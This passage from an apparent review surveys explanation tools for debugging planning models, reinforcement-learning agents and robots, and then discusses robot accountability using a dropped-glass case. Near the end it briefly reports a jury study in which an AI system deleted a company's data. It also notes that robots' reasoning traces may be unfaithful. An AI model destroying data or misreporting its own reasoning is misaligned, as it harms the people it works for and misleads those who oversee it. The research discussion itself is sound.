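In the researchers' example, the designer of the car inspection chatbot has made two mistakes. The chatbot never records that the user has checked the spark plugs, and it cannot take the lead in the conversation. The first simplified model exposes the spark plug mistake. After the designer fixes it, the planner finds a solution, but the user has to lead every conversation. The designer then enters a sample conversation in which the chatbot takes the lead, and asks the tool why this conversation is impossible. The tool produces an even smaller model that exposes the second mistake.

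Sreedharan and colleagues tested the tool on three chatbots by deleting parts of their models. The simplified models kept 12% to 15% of the conditions for the car chatbot, about 6% for a data science assistant, and less than 3% for a chatbot that recommends credit cards. In one credit card case, the designer would have had to check only three of about 2,160 conditions. The tool took two to four minutes to simplify each faulty car model. One credit card model took 18 minutes and another exceeded the one-hour limit, so Sreedharan and colleagues' claim that the method is fast enough for real-time use seems generous.

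They also built three car models with up to six separate causes of failure each, and used the tool to repair them one step at a time. Two became solvable. In the third, they fixed two problems before the tool ran out of time.

These results show that the tool greatly reduces how much a designer has to read. They don't show that designers fix models faster or more accurately, because the researchers made all the repairs themselves. Sreedharan and colleagues cite an earlier user study in which people found this kind of simplification useful. They leave a trial with experienced chatbot designers to future work, and warn that it would be difficult to separate the effect of the explanations from that of the interface.

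Other ways to explain an unsolvable problem include "excuses", which are changes that would make the problem solvable, and certificates, which are formal proofs that no solution exists. Sreedharan and colleagues say that excuses give designers no insight into how to fix the specification and that, for the most part, only machines can read certificates. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) agrees that certificates are unsuitable for end users but considers them useful to designers of planning models and algorithms.

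A developer who can write down a plan that ought to work has a more direct method. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) describes software that checks such a plan against the model, finds the first step whose conditions are not met, and explains the problem in plain language. For the duck, the software would report that putting the pitcher down requires a regular surface, and the developer could correct that rule.

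One experiment measured how well people find errors in planning models, though it tested an editing aid, not explanations. Strobel and Kirsch (2020), in *MyPDDL*, report that people who saw a faulty file with its syntax highlighted in colour found 36% more errors than people who saw plain text. *Planning in the Wild* (2015) describes the test, in which eight people with no experience of planning had six minutes to search a 54-line file containing 17 errors. The sample is tiny, but the argument for explanations needs experiments of this kind, which measure the errors people find with and without a tool.

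### Repair from test plans

Software can also correct a planning model without explaining anything to a person. *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this using both plans that are known to fail and plans that should succeed. The program runs all the plans, lists the changes that could correct each wrong result, and looks for the smallest set of changes that gives every plan the right result.

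The smallest repair can be wrong. Suppose a robot's model lacks the rule about heavy cups, and the only test is a plan in which its light arm tries to lift one. A rule that a light arm cannot pick up anything would pass this test but make the robot useless. A second test, in which the same arm successfully lifts a light cup, would rule out that repair.

*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) compared this program with language models on 12 planning models that researchers had damaged by randomly adding or removing conditions and effects. The program's repairs passed every test but included only 41% of the changes needed to restore the originals. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.49. The best language model, GLM 5.2, scored 0.87 when given only the damaged file. However, its repairs passed only 82% of the tests on average,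 and 6% for one planning model. Among language models that also received the test plans, the best average pass rate was 92%.

The language models have an advantage because they can use the names in the file. A reader can guess from the name "pickup" that the object should end up in the robot's hand, but the symbolic program ignores names. Bavandpour and Bercher left out one planning model because its names are deliberately misleading. The other planning models came from planning competitions, so the correct versions may have been in the language models' training data, which would make the task easier than repairing a new robot's rules.

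Bavandpour and Bercher suggest that a repair is a kind of explanation, since it shows the developer why a plan failed and what would have made it work. But GLM 5.2 found most of the faults without seeing a failed plan or an explanation of one. Developers can now get that help by giving a language model only the file, so a fair test of an explanation tool would have to measure how much more the tool helps.

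## Finding and fixing faults in learned behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward after each one. It learns a policy that picks the action with the highest estimated future reward. This policy has no written rules that an engineer could repair. When the robot later behaves badly, the fault may lie in the reward, the training conditions, the sensors or the code.

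Finding such faults is also the main practical use of explanation tools. A 2020 survey of explanation systems in use found that the main users were engineers debugging a model (cited in Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*).

### Five tools and the faults they could expose

| Tool | What the developer gets | A fault it could expose | A fault it could miss |
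|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | The pixels that most influenced one action | The policy responds to the background instead of the object | A badly chosen reward |
| Reward decomposition | The expected reward for each action, split by source | One source of reward counts for too much or too little | A sensor that reads wrongly |
| Counterfactual state | A similar scene in which the agent would act differently | The policy ignores something it should respond to | A problem that builds up over many steps |
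| Selected clips | Short videos of important moments | Bad behaviour in rare situations | A trigger that comes before the clip starts |
| Decision tree | A readable approximation of the whole policy | A wrong rule that the policy applies consistently | Behaviour that the simplified tree leaves out |

The decision tree is trained to imitate the network, so it is a post hoc explanation and may differ from the original. Correcting a branch of the tree would not correct the network. But if the developer runs the tree on the robot in place of the network, the tree's branches are the actual reasons for what the robot does.

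If a robot model writes a reasoning trace, developers can inspect that too. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) describes a trace that showed a robot had mistaken a hammer for a screwdriver, but warns that such inspection is not "bullet-proof", since the robot may not follow the reasoning it writes.

### An agent that settles for small treasures

Rachum and colleagues illustrate reward decomposition with a six-by-six grid where large treasures are worth 10, small ones are worth 1, and pits are worth −5. Reaching any treasure or pit ends the game. Suppose an agent has a small treasure one step to its left and a large one five steps away, four to the right and then one up. On the second step to the right, it has a 10% chance of slipping into a pit.

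Reinforcement learning usually makes later rewards count for less. It multiplies each reward by a discount factor, γ, once for every step of delay. The value of taking action a in state s is then the expected total:

`Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]`

Since this is a sum, a developer can split it by where the rewards come from:

`Q = Q_large + Q_small + Q_pit`

With γ = 0.99, the two parts for going right are:

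`Q_large = 0.9 × 10 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 8.65`
`Q_pit = 0.1 × (−5) × 0.99 ≈ −0.50`

Going right is therefore worth about 8.15 and going left is worth 1, so the agent goes right. In one fault from Rachum and colleagues' list, someone has set γ to 0.3. In another, someone has cut the large treasure's reward from 10 to 1.5.

| Agent | Left: small treasure | Right: large treasure | Right: pit | Right: total | Choice |
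|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1.00 | 8.65 | −0.50 | 8.15 | Right |
| γ = 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.07 | −0.15 | −0.08 | Left |
| Large treasure worth 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.30 | −0.50 | 0.80 | Left |

Both faulty agents take the small treasure, so a video would not distinguish them, but the decomposition does. The low discount factor shrinks the value of everything in the future, and shrinks the treasure's value much more than the pit's because the treasure is further away. The reduced reward leaves the pit's value unchanged.

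The developer needs a fault-free agent for comparison, or at least a good idea of what the values should be. A real agent also has to learn these values, and they may be wrong. Both faults are single numbers in the source code, so somebody might notice them just by reading the code.

In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) point out that raw values mean little to ordinary users, who learn nothing useful when a robot says it went left "because the Q-value is −0.181". They propose reporting the probability of success instead, such as 73.6%. In their simplest method, the robot calculates this probability by dividing the number of times an action led to success from a given state by the number of times it took that action there.

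This probability of success could also help developers, because it does not depend on the reward. If the task is to collect the large treasure, and the agent goes left although going right succeeds 90% of the time, the reward probably doesn't match the task. Another of Cruz and colleagues' methods saves memory by calculating the probability from the Q-values, but the result would then depend on the reward.

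### The agent that could not see its own ship

Olson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, tested whether counterfactual images help people find a fault. Their software produces an image in roughly this way:

1. It takes a scene from a video game and the network's internal summary of that scene.
2. It looks for the nearest summary at which the agent would choose a different action.
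3. A second network draws a scene that fits the new choice and otherwise changes as little as possible.
4. The software highlights the differences between the two scenes.

The test required an agent with a fault that people could not spot by watching it play Space Invaders. Making one took several attempts. An agent that could not see half the screen stayed in the other half, and one that could not see bullets spent most of its time hiding under the barriers. Finally, the researchers hid the agent's own ship from it. With enough training, this agent scored almost as well as a normal one.

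Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning watched a video of each agent and tried to identify the faulty one. They then studied 20 scenes with counterfactuals, noted what each agent seemed to pay attention to, saw a chart of their own notes, and answered again. Half saw generated counterfactual images, and the other half saw the closest matching real frames in which the agent had acted differently.

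| Counterfactuals | Identified the faulty agent before | Identified it after |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Nearest real frames | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

Nobody in the group shown generated images had correctly named the specific fault before seeing them, but 60% did afterwards. The faulty agent's ship never moved in these images, which was the clue. The real frames often differed from the original scene in many ways at once, and in one example the ship had moved, which hid the fault.

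The second group's decline was not statistically significant, but its members did not benefit. Yet all 60 participants said the explanations were useful. A study that measured only satisfaction, as Krarup and colleagues' study of planners did, would have missed the difference.

This is good evidence that an explanation can help people find a fault in a learned policy, but the test was fairly easy. Participants knew that one of two agents had a fault, chose from four possible blind spots, and did not have to repair the agent. Olson and colleagues had also selected a fault that was hard to see on video, so video was a weak alternative to the images.

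Generated images can also mislead. In one scene from another game, the software drew two submarines, although no scene in its training data had more than one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reproduces a Ms Pac-Man scene from the same method in which Ms Pac-Man herself is missing. A developer could easily conclude that the agent had a blind spot, when the image generator had left out a small object. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) presents a later method. Its user study again found that counterfactuals can help people understand an agent's strategy, but also identified deficiencies in the counterfactuals.

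### Choosing which clips to watch

HIGHLIGHTS is a program that ranks moments in an agent's behaviour by importance and shows video clips of the top ones. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compares it with ASQ-IT, which lets the user ask for clips. The user chooses from menus how a clip should start and end and what should change or stay the same in between. For example, the user might ask for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. ASQ-IT turns these choices into a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, and searches recordings of the agent for matches.

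The researchers built a simulated car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car directly below it on the screen. From then on, it tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students watched two clips of this and proposed possible triggers. Eight then checked their ideas with ASQ-IT, and five with 40 clips from HIGHLIGHTS. Students earned 3 points for the exact trigger, 2 for a first answer that listed it among several guesses, and 1 for a partly correct trigger.

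The ASQ-IT group's average rose from 1.0 to 1.88, while the HIGHLIGHTS group's fell from 2.0 to 1.4. Four of the eight ASQ-IT users finished with the exact trigger, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. Three HIGHLIGHTS users had the right answer but abandoned it for a vaguer one. They could not ask for a clip that would prove them wrong, and one said that even 100 more videos of the same behaviour would not help.

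These averages need some care because the samples are too small for a statistical comparison. Both groups made their first guesses before using their tool on this fault, so the ASQ-IT group's poor start is not strong evidence against the tool. The final answer had to be a single trigger, so nobody could score 2 points on it. This exaggerates the HIGHLIGHTS group's decline, because three of its five users started with 2 points and two of them dropped to 1.

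It makes sense that repeated checking helped. One student tested whether the lane mattered by asking for clips with a car below but no particular lane, then tested whether the lane alone was enough to trigger the behaviour. This is more like running an experiment than receiving an explanation, because the clips show the behaviour but not the reason for it. ASQ-IT can search only for conditions that an expert has defined in advance. If the car's speed had been the trigger, it would not have been in the menus.

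### Rules that repair the policy

Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, use explanations to change what an agent does. Their program, LEGIBLE, works in four stages:

1. It runs the policy many times and extracts rules that describe what the policy usually does or avoids. In Pac-Man, one rule was not to go north when there is a wall to the north and no food that way.
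2. It generalises each rule using symmetries that a person has supplied, so the rule about north produces rules about east, south and west.
3. It runs the policy again and enforces the new rules. If the reward rises significantly, the policy had failed to learn the general rule.
4. It combines the sets of rules that raise the reward and leaves them in force.

The policy itself does not change, because the rules simply override some of its choices. Tappler and colleagues compared this with training the policy for twice as long. Here are the average rewards for four of their 11 tasks:

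| Task | Original policy | With rules | Trained twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast highway driving | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 777.2 | 499.0 |
| Pac-Man, original level | 1,590.5 | 2,013.6 | 1,552.4 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |

Tappler and colleagues report their largest improvement, 273%, in fast highway driving and only a marginal gain at the intersection. The averages in the table give about 303% for fast highway driving, so they may have calculated the figure for each policy separately.

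Much of the improvement may come from the symmetries. A developer who knows that left and right are interchangeable on a highway could also train the policy on mirrored scenes, which would be a fairer comparison than more of the same training. Tappler and colleagues also tried random rules of similar length. These revealed weaknesses more often than LEGIBLE's rules in three of the five driving tasks, including fast highway driving, where 20% of the random sets revealed weaknesses, compared with 12% of LEGIBLE's. Random rules give a developer less idea of what went wrong, but LEGIBLE's software, like the Baxter's axiom learning, made its repairs without anyone reading the explanation or needing to understand the fault.

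### People diagnosing robots

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied people who might have to help a stuck robot at home or at work. Seventy non-experts saw a simulated Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, fail to move objects from a table to a counter. They had to identify the cause of each failure and a solution. One group received no explanation. The others received one of four kinds of explanation, ranging from "Robot could not find the object" to one that added the robot's last successful step and the reason for the failure, such as the object being hidden from view.

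Explanations that included the reason for a failure helped people identify its cause significantly better than no explanation or a report of only the failed action. They also helped people choose solutions better than no explanation did. The fullest explanation worked best, especially for internal faults that people could not see in the pictures.

In a second study with 41 people, a neural network wrote the explanations for failures in an office it had not seen in training. Averaged across training runs, about 82% of its explanations were correct. With explanations from the best version of the network, people identified causes about as well as with hand-written ones. They chose solutions better than with no explanation, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.060).

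However, the task was much easier than debugging. The explanation "The object is hidden from view" already gave the diagnosis, which the researchers knew because they had caused the failure. The study therefore supports giving a correct diagnosis to someone standing next to the robot, but it is weaker evidence that explanations help a developer find a fault nobody has diagnosed.

Tests on physical robots have given mixed results. Wang and colleagues found that narrations made people faster at diagnosing failures but no more accurate. They tested only four failures, all from the task of putting a cup in a sink. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a pilot in which a wheelchair-mounted robot explained why it was not offering certain tasks, such as grasping a thermos, and could offer them once a dialogue had resolved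 the problem. However, the experimenters conducted the dialogue themselves.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, come closer to a repair by ordinary users. Suppose someone shows a robot arm how to carry a coffee cup across a table, keeping the cup upright but passing a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it. It scores a movement τ as a weighted sum of features φ, such as the cup's angle and its distance from the laptop:

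`R(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + …`

Features that people deliberately control tend to vary little between demonstrations. The robot looks for features that vary more and tells the person about them, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." The person demonstrates the task again with this in mind, and the robot relearns the weights θ.

In a user study with a real Franka arm, people who received these explanations gave more informative corrections than people who had no guidance or only watched the robot. Watching is a sensible baseline because owners would otherwise rely on it. The explanation describes a gap in what the robot has learned rather than a past decision. The robot can ask only about features already on its list, so it will never mention the distance to the laptop if the list doesn't include it.

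Developers can also use explanations without involving users. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* reports that changes in a policy's internal features help detect and explain failures, both in simulation and on a physical robot. It interprets a feature by relating it to the robot's movement and surroundings, then changing the feature's activity and observing the effect. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) also addresses repair. It diagnoses where failures arise, uses this to choose what to change, and tracks how the remaining failures shift. Tracking matters because a robot that no longer drops cups may now fail at opening doors, a step it never reached before.

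### When explanations did not help

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately damaged image classifiers to check whether saliency maps and similar methods revealed the damage. In one test, they put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The classifier learned the backgrounds so well that it was 97% accurate on pictures with no animals. The maps correctly highlighted the backgrounds.

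The maps were much less useful for other faults. When Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels on 10% of the training images, the maps for those images looked much like a correctly trained model's maps. When they replaced some of the network's learned weights with fresh starting values, several methods produced almost unchanged maps. A developer could conclude from such a map that a badly damaged network was working normally.

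They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog breed classifier. The testers saw the images, the predicted breeds and the maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready for sale. They rejected most of the faulty models, mainly because the breeds were wrong. The maps did expose one fault, a model's reliance on backgrounds, but that model still received median ratings of 2 or 3, depending on the map, and some testers recommended it. People may rely more on explanations when they can't judge the answers for themselves. Adebayo and colleagues also thought other kinds of explanation looked promising, such as tracing an error to the training images behind it.

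Rachum and colleagues summarise three later comparisons with language models, which were also discouraging. In ALMANACS (2023), an automated predictor did no better with any explanation method than with no explanation. In Pando (2026), most methods that look inside a model did no better than questioning it from outside with the same budget. AuditBench (2026) found that tools which score well when tested on their own often fail to help an AI agent investigate a model. None of these tests involved robots, but they are a good reason to compare every tool with a baseline that doesn't use it.

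### Scoring an explanation by the repair

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) called for a shared collection of deliberately faulty models, because it was hard to measure whether explanations help with debugging. In August 2026, Rachum and colleagues proposed EvalXRL, a benchmark of this kind for reinforcement learning. A coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) receives a broken agent and one explanation tool. It can use the tool as often as its budget allows, change the code, retrain the broken agent and submit a repair.

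The benchmark does not ask the coding agent to name the fault. It measures the performance P of the repaired agent:

`score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_healthy − P_broken)`

The main score is limited to between 0 and 1. If the broken agent earns 2 points, the healthy one earns 8 and the repaired one earns 6.5, the repair has recovered 4.5 of the 6 lost points, for a score of 0.75. If a coding agent without an explanation tool scores 0.70 on the same fault, the tool's contribution is only 0.05. Rachum and colleagues will also report scores without the limits, because an attempted repair that makes the agent worse would otherwise score 0, the same as one that does nothing.

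They plan two controls. In the no-method baseline, the coding agent has only the code, the network and the environment. In the "cheat oracle", it also receives a plain description of the fault. The gap between the two should roughly show how much a perfect diagnosis could help.

They make three predictions:

- Different tools will help with different faults, so no single ranking will describe them all.
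- The cheat oracle will do very well but not always perfectly, because a fix can be harder to carry out than to identify.
- At least one tool will make the repair of at least one fault significantly worse than having no tool.

The last prediction is plausible because an explanation can be true and still mislead. On the treasure grid, a saliency map might correctly show that the large treasure had almost no influence on the agent's choice. A coding agent might then look for the fault in that agent's vision when the actual fault is a discount factor of 0.3.

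The proposal reported no results, and Rachum and colleagues left the pilot to a follow-up paper. None of the planned tasks (the treasure grid, data-centre cooling and traffic lights) involves a physical robot, so a good score would not show that a tool helps with one. Scores will also depend on the quality of the tool's instructions and examples. Language models may recognise standard faults from their training data, although the no-method baseline should show how much this helps.

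Rachum and colleagues expect that a tool that doesn't help a language model is unlikely to help a person, though they suggest checking the results with about 12 experienced programmers. Their expectation seems doubtful for saliency maps and video clips, which are designed for people to look at.

### If the debugger can read the code

A coding agent with the source code, the network and a simulator can in principle compute most of what these tools would show it, so an explanation would save it work or direct its attention but add little information. For the two faults on the treasure grid, the agent may not need an explanation even for that, because a discount factor of 0.3 is unusual enough to stand out in the code. Similarly, the language model that repaired most of the damaged planning models did so from the file alone.

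Some faults do not appear in the code. Rachum and colleagues give the example of a cooling system trained on summer weather and then used in winter. Every line of its program is correct. An explanation might show that the policy responds strangely to cold air, but a coding agent could find the problem without an explanation by running the system in simulated weather from each month.

Extra information from ordinary debugging tools is not necessarily useful, even when all of it is accurate. Rachum and colleagues cite one study in which access to a standard debugger raised language models' scores on a software repair benchmark. In another, adding complete records of a program's execution helped in only two of six cases.

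Explanations should be more valuable when experiments are slow or dangerous. A coding agent can crash a simulated car thousands of times to find what triggers a fault, but it cannot do this with a real haulage truck or a robot that feeds people. If only ten trials are possible, a tool that suggests which one to run first could save a lot of time.

Rachum and colleagues argue that a tool which fails to help a coding agent with full access is unlikely to help one with less. The opposite may be true, because an agent with full access has the least need of an explanation. A benchmark for robots could limit the number of trials and measure whether the tool helps more as the limit falls.

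## How an explanation helps to hold someone accountable

A widely used definition of accountability includes explaining one's conduct, whereas a developer can sometimes repair a robot without an explanation. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament or professional tribunal. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but the definition also fits a company whose robot has injured someone.

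### What the robot can contribute

Bovens divides the accountability process into informing, debating and judging. A robot's explanation is most useful for informing the forum because it can give causes, such as what the robot detected, which rule it applied or what someone told it to do. It may also help in the debate if the robot can answer follow-up questions. But when the forum passes judgement, fining a robot would achieve nothing because it has nothing to lose, whereas a court can make a company pay compensation and a hospital can discipline a nurse.

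People also have to justify the robot's actions. A robot might report that it moved quickly because its settings favoured speed, but only the person who chose those settings, or their employer, can defend the choice.

In *Should Care Robots Answer?*, Kropf reaches a similar conclusion about healthcare robots. A care robot can be "answerable" in a minimal sense if it reliably reports the processes that guide its actions, but it cannot be sincere in the stronger sense of standing behind its reasons or being morally committed to them. Even the minimal sense requires a faithful explanation, and the reasoning traces of learned models are often unfaithful.

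Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency, because disclosing information does not guarantee that any forum will examine it. For example, a manufacturer could publish every explanation its robots gave without ever having to answer questions about them.

### A dropped glass

Suppose a care robot is bringing a hospital patient a glass of water and drops it beside the bed, and the patient cuts a hand on the pieces. A log shows that the gripper closed, the arm moved and the glass fell. At least four causes could explain that log, and who is responsible depends on which one it was.

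| Cause | What the robot could truthfully report | Who would probably have to answer | What they would have to justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty force sensor | It measured a firm grip | The hospital if it skipped maintenance, otherwise the manufacturer or its supplier | The maintenance, or the choice of sensor |
| Learned grasp | Its network rated this grip as likely to hold | The company that trained the network | The training data and the tests on wet glasses |
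| Missing rule | It knew of nothing that prevented it from carrying the glass | The company that wrote the rules | Why nobody foresaw the problem |
| User's order | A nurse told it to hurry, so it exceeded its usual speed | The nurse, the hospital, or the manufacturer that allowed the override | The order, the nurse's training, or the override |

In the first three cases, the robot's answer is true but does not identify the fault, so an engineer would have to compare it with other evidence, such as a test of the sensor.

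Even a correct diagnosis only identifies a component, which somebody must then connect to a person or organisation. This can be difficult because so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders struggle to work out who did what, which Bovens calls the "problem of many hands". Courts often avoid the difficulty by holding the whole organisation to account. A forum can instead pursue the person at the top, any member, or each individual according to their contribution. Bovens considers individual accountability the most morally adequate for punishment, but it also requires the most information.

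The value of the robot's explanation therefore depends on whom the forum is trying to hold accountable. If one manufacturer built the sensor, trained the network and wrote the rules, the patient may be able to claim against it without knowing which of the three failed. The explanation matters much more if separate companies supplied these parts, or if the manufacturer blames the nurse.

### When someone is owed an explanation

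In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) make the most developed case for explanation. These lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists argue that society demands an explanation when a decision affected someone else, there is reason to suspect an error, and there is some value in knowing whether the decision was wrong, usually because the victim can claim compensation or someone can keep the error from happening again. The dropped glass meets all these conditions. They don't want an explanation for every decision, since producing one takes time and effort that might do more good elsewhere.

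They also say the explanation should identify the main factors in the decision, show whether changing one of them would have changed the result, or show why two similar cases ended differently. A court does not need to follow every calculation inside the system. Someone can often find this information by changing the inputs and seeing whether the decision changes.

If f is the AI system, x is the input at the time, and e is a simpler rule that people can understand, the explanation is faithful around that decision when:

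`e(x′) = f(x′) for every x′ close to x`

For example, the explanation might be that the robot gripped gently because it recognised the glass as fragile. An investigator could test this by giving the same grasp network an image of a similar plastic cup. If the network still chose a gentle grip, the explanation would be wrong.

This is a weaker standard than the one Sheh and Monteath set for an introspective explanation, because a separate program could meet it without using the robot's actual reasoning. The weaker standard may be enough for a court that only wants to know whether one factor made a difference.

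In many civil cases, the claimant first presents evidence of a mistake, and the defendant then has to offer an innocent explanation or concede. A human doctor can usually explain a diagnosis afterwards, but an AI system may have deleted the information needed to do so. Doshi-Velez and colleagues want AI systems to be able to explain themselves wherever the law would require a human to do so, partly to stop people from using machines to avoid accountability. They acknowledge that this could burden small companies and sometimes make a system less accurate. Lawyers may also ask about a factor nobody anticipated, and an AI system may be unable to answer without new training data.

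Dignum (2017), in *Responsible Autonomy*, adds that there must be a clear chain of responsibility from the machine's decision to its user, owner, manufacturer and developer. A robot can usually describe only the beginning of that chain. It might be able to report that its grasp network chose a weak grip, but not that a manager cancelled the tests on wet glasses. According to Dignum, a machine that causes harm but cannot explain it is responsible without being accountable. On Bovens's definition, the machine would not be accountable even if it could explain the harm, because it could not face consequences.

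Farooq and Iqbal (2025), in *Towards Transparent Ethical AI*, write that being able to trace a robot's decisions is critical for assigning accountability when health or safety is at stake. Like Mota and colleagues, they argue for this without testing it.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers worry that nobody may deserve the blame for what a learning machine does. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) summarises this debate, which Andreas Matthias started. We normally hold people responsible for things they could control and could know about. The makers of a machine that keeps learning have less control over its behaviour and cannot fully predict it. If its users cannot fully predict it either, there is a "responsibility gap", in which no person can appropriately be held responsible.

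An explanation helps more to establish what people knew or could have known than what they could control. If investigators establish that the care robot's network treated the wet glass as a dry one, a court can ask whether an ordinary test would have revealed the mistake, though the finding doesn't prove that the developers could have predicted it. The company also cannot plead ignorance if another robot drops a wet glass a month later.

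Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven set two conditions for "meaningful human control". The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of a human, and somebody has to understand its capabilities and their effects. Explanations should mainly help with the second condition. A hospital could understand that its robot ignores patients' wishes and still lack meaningful control over it.

Other philosophers think people can avoid the gap. Johnson argues that it arises only if people choose to build machines they cannot control or understand. Champagne and Tonkens, writing about automated warfare, propose that someone with high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance. If the head of the robot company did this, the company would have to answer for the glass whatever the cause.

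Ordinary people may not see much of a gap in responsibility either. Experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that participants still tended to hold developers causally responsible when an AI system played a leading part in the harm. This is evidence about what the public thinks, and the public could be wrong about what the developers deserve.

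### Doing without the robot's reasons

A forum might judge the people behind a robot without learning why it acted. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, argues that accountability depends on traceability, the ability to understand a system's outputs through its design and development process. According to Lima and colleagues, Kroll's tools include structured logs and reproducible results. Cobbe and colleagues propose a similar approach called "reviewability", with records that run from the decision to commission the system through training, use and investigation.

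In the case of the dropped glass, such records could show why the hospital wanted a robot on that ward, which objects the developers tested and who approved the release. This is a strong objection to relying on the robot's explanation, because a forum judges people's conduct, and the robot has very little information about it.

The main reply is that good procedures and test results may not settle an individual case. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that statistics can justify using a system, but say that statistics cannot be used to assign blame or innocence for a particular decision. If the robot drops one glass in 10,000, that may be an excellent record, but the patient can't tell from it whether this glass fell because of the nurse's order. Mathematical guarantees would be better still, but they require a precisely specified problem, which a robot on a hospital ward doesn't have. Kroll's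 logs would also provide much of the material for an explanation. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the robot should explain the decision itself or an expert can work out the explanation from the records.

The philosopher Scott Robbins objects to requiring every AI system to be explainable. He thinks the outcome or the use of the system is what needs justifying, so any requirement should apply to particular decisions and not to the technology in general. The hospital should have to justify letting a robot carry glass near frail patients, but it would not need a robot that can explain every grip. For low-stakes tasks, it might need no explanations.

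This is sensible for most of what a care robot does. But sometimes nobody can judge an outcome without knowing the reason for it. If the robot refuses to bring a patient water, it may be right because the patient is about to have surgery, or wrong because it has confused two patients. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also consider explanation best suited to problems where the objectives are unclear and the inputs may be wrong. Robbins does not reject explanations entirely. Lima and colleagues cite his argument that explainable systems help keep humans in control and therefore responsible.

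Strict liability makes the reason for a decision legally irrelevant, because a defendant that caused an injury has to pay even if it was not careless. In American product liability law, someone injured by a poor design can recover damages without showing why the manufacturer chose it. The usual rationale is that manufacturers, unlike consumers, have the resources to test their products. Manufacturers can also insure against injuries and spread the cost among their customers.

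For a broken glass and a small cut, strict liability is probably better than a system that requires proof of fault, since an investigation could cost far more than the compensation. But the claimant still has to show what caused the injury, so the robot's account may matter if the manufacturer says that a visitor knocked its arm. Strict liability also provides only part of what Bovens means by accountability, because the company faces consequences without having to explain its conduct. It may pay for the glass and change nothing, although paying for every broken glass gives it a good reason to find out why they break.

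### Who ends up with the blame

Lima and colleagues object that explanations could lead people to blame the wrong party. They focus on post hoc explanations from decision-making algorithms and give two ways this could happen.

A machine that gives reasons may seem to have intentions. People blame others partly for the reasons behind their actions, so they may blame the machine and overlook its developers. An explanation can also make the people affected by a decision seem to have more control than they do. If a robot explains that it dropped the glass because the patient reached for it too early, the patient may appear to be at fault, even though nobody had told them when to reach. Designers choose what the explanation includes, so they could encourage either mistake to protect themselves.

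Some advice on robot design would make the first problem worse. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* recommends that a robot using a certain kind of apology "should take full responsibility". If a robot takes full responsibility for a patient's cut hand, the patient has nobody to claim against. People do seem to like robots that admit their mistakes, though. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), one participant reported feeling "more pleased" when the robot gave the reason for its mistake and apologised.

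Lima and colleagues nevertheless consider explainable systems necessary for responsible use. They favor models that people can understand directly over post hoc explanations, and they recommend wording that does not present the algorithm as an independent agent. For example, the care robot could say "The manufacturer's grip software estimated that the glass was dry" instead of "I misjudged the glass", which would at least tell the patient which company to ask.

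A nurse or other operator may also take the blame for a fault in the system. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An explanation can shift blame to the operator even when it is true and easy to understand. For example, a robot might say "The nurse told me to hurry" when the fall would not have happened without a faulty sensor. A robot that reports only one of the shortest chains of reasons, as the Baxter does, could mention the order and leave out the sensor. A fuller explanation might protect the nurse by showing that the robot accepted the order without giving a warning.

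In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the blame people assign to a machine. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as one in which an AI system deleted a company's data. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. After learning that an AI system cannot legally bear fault, they divided the fault again among the other three.

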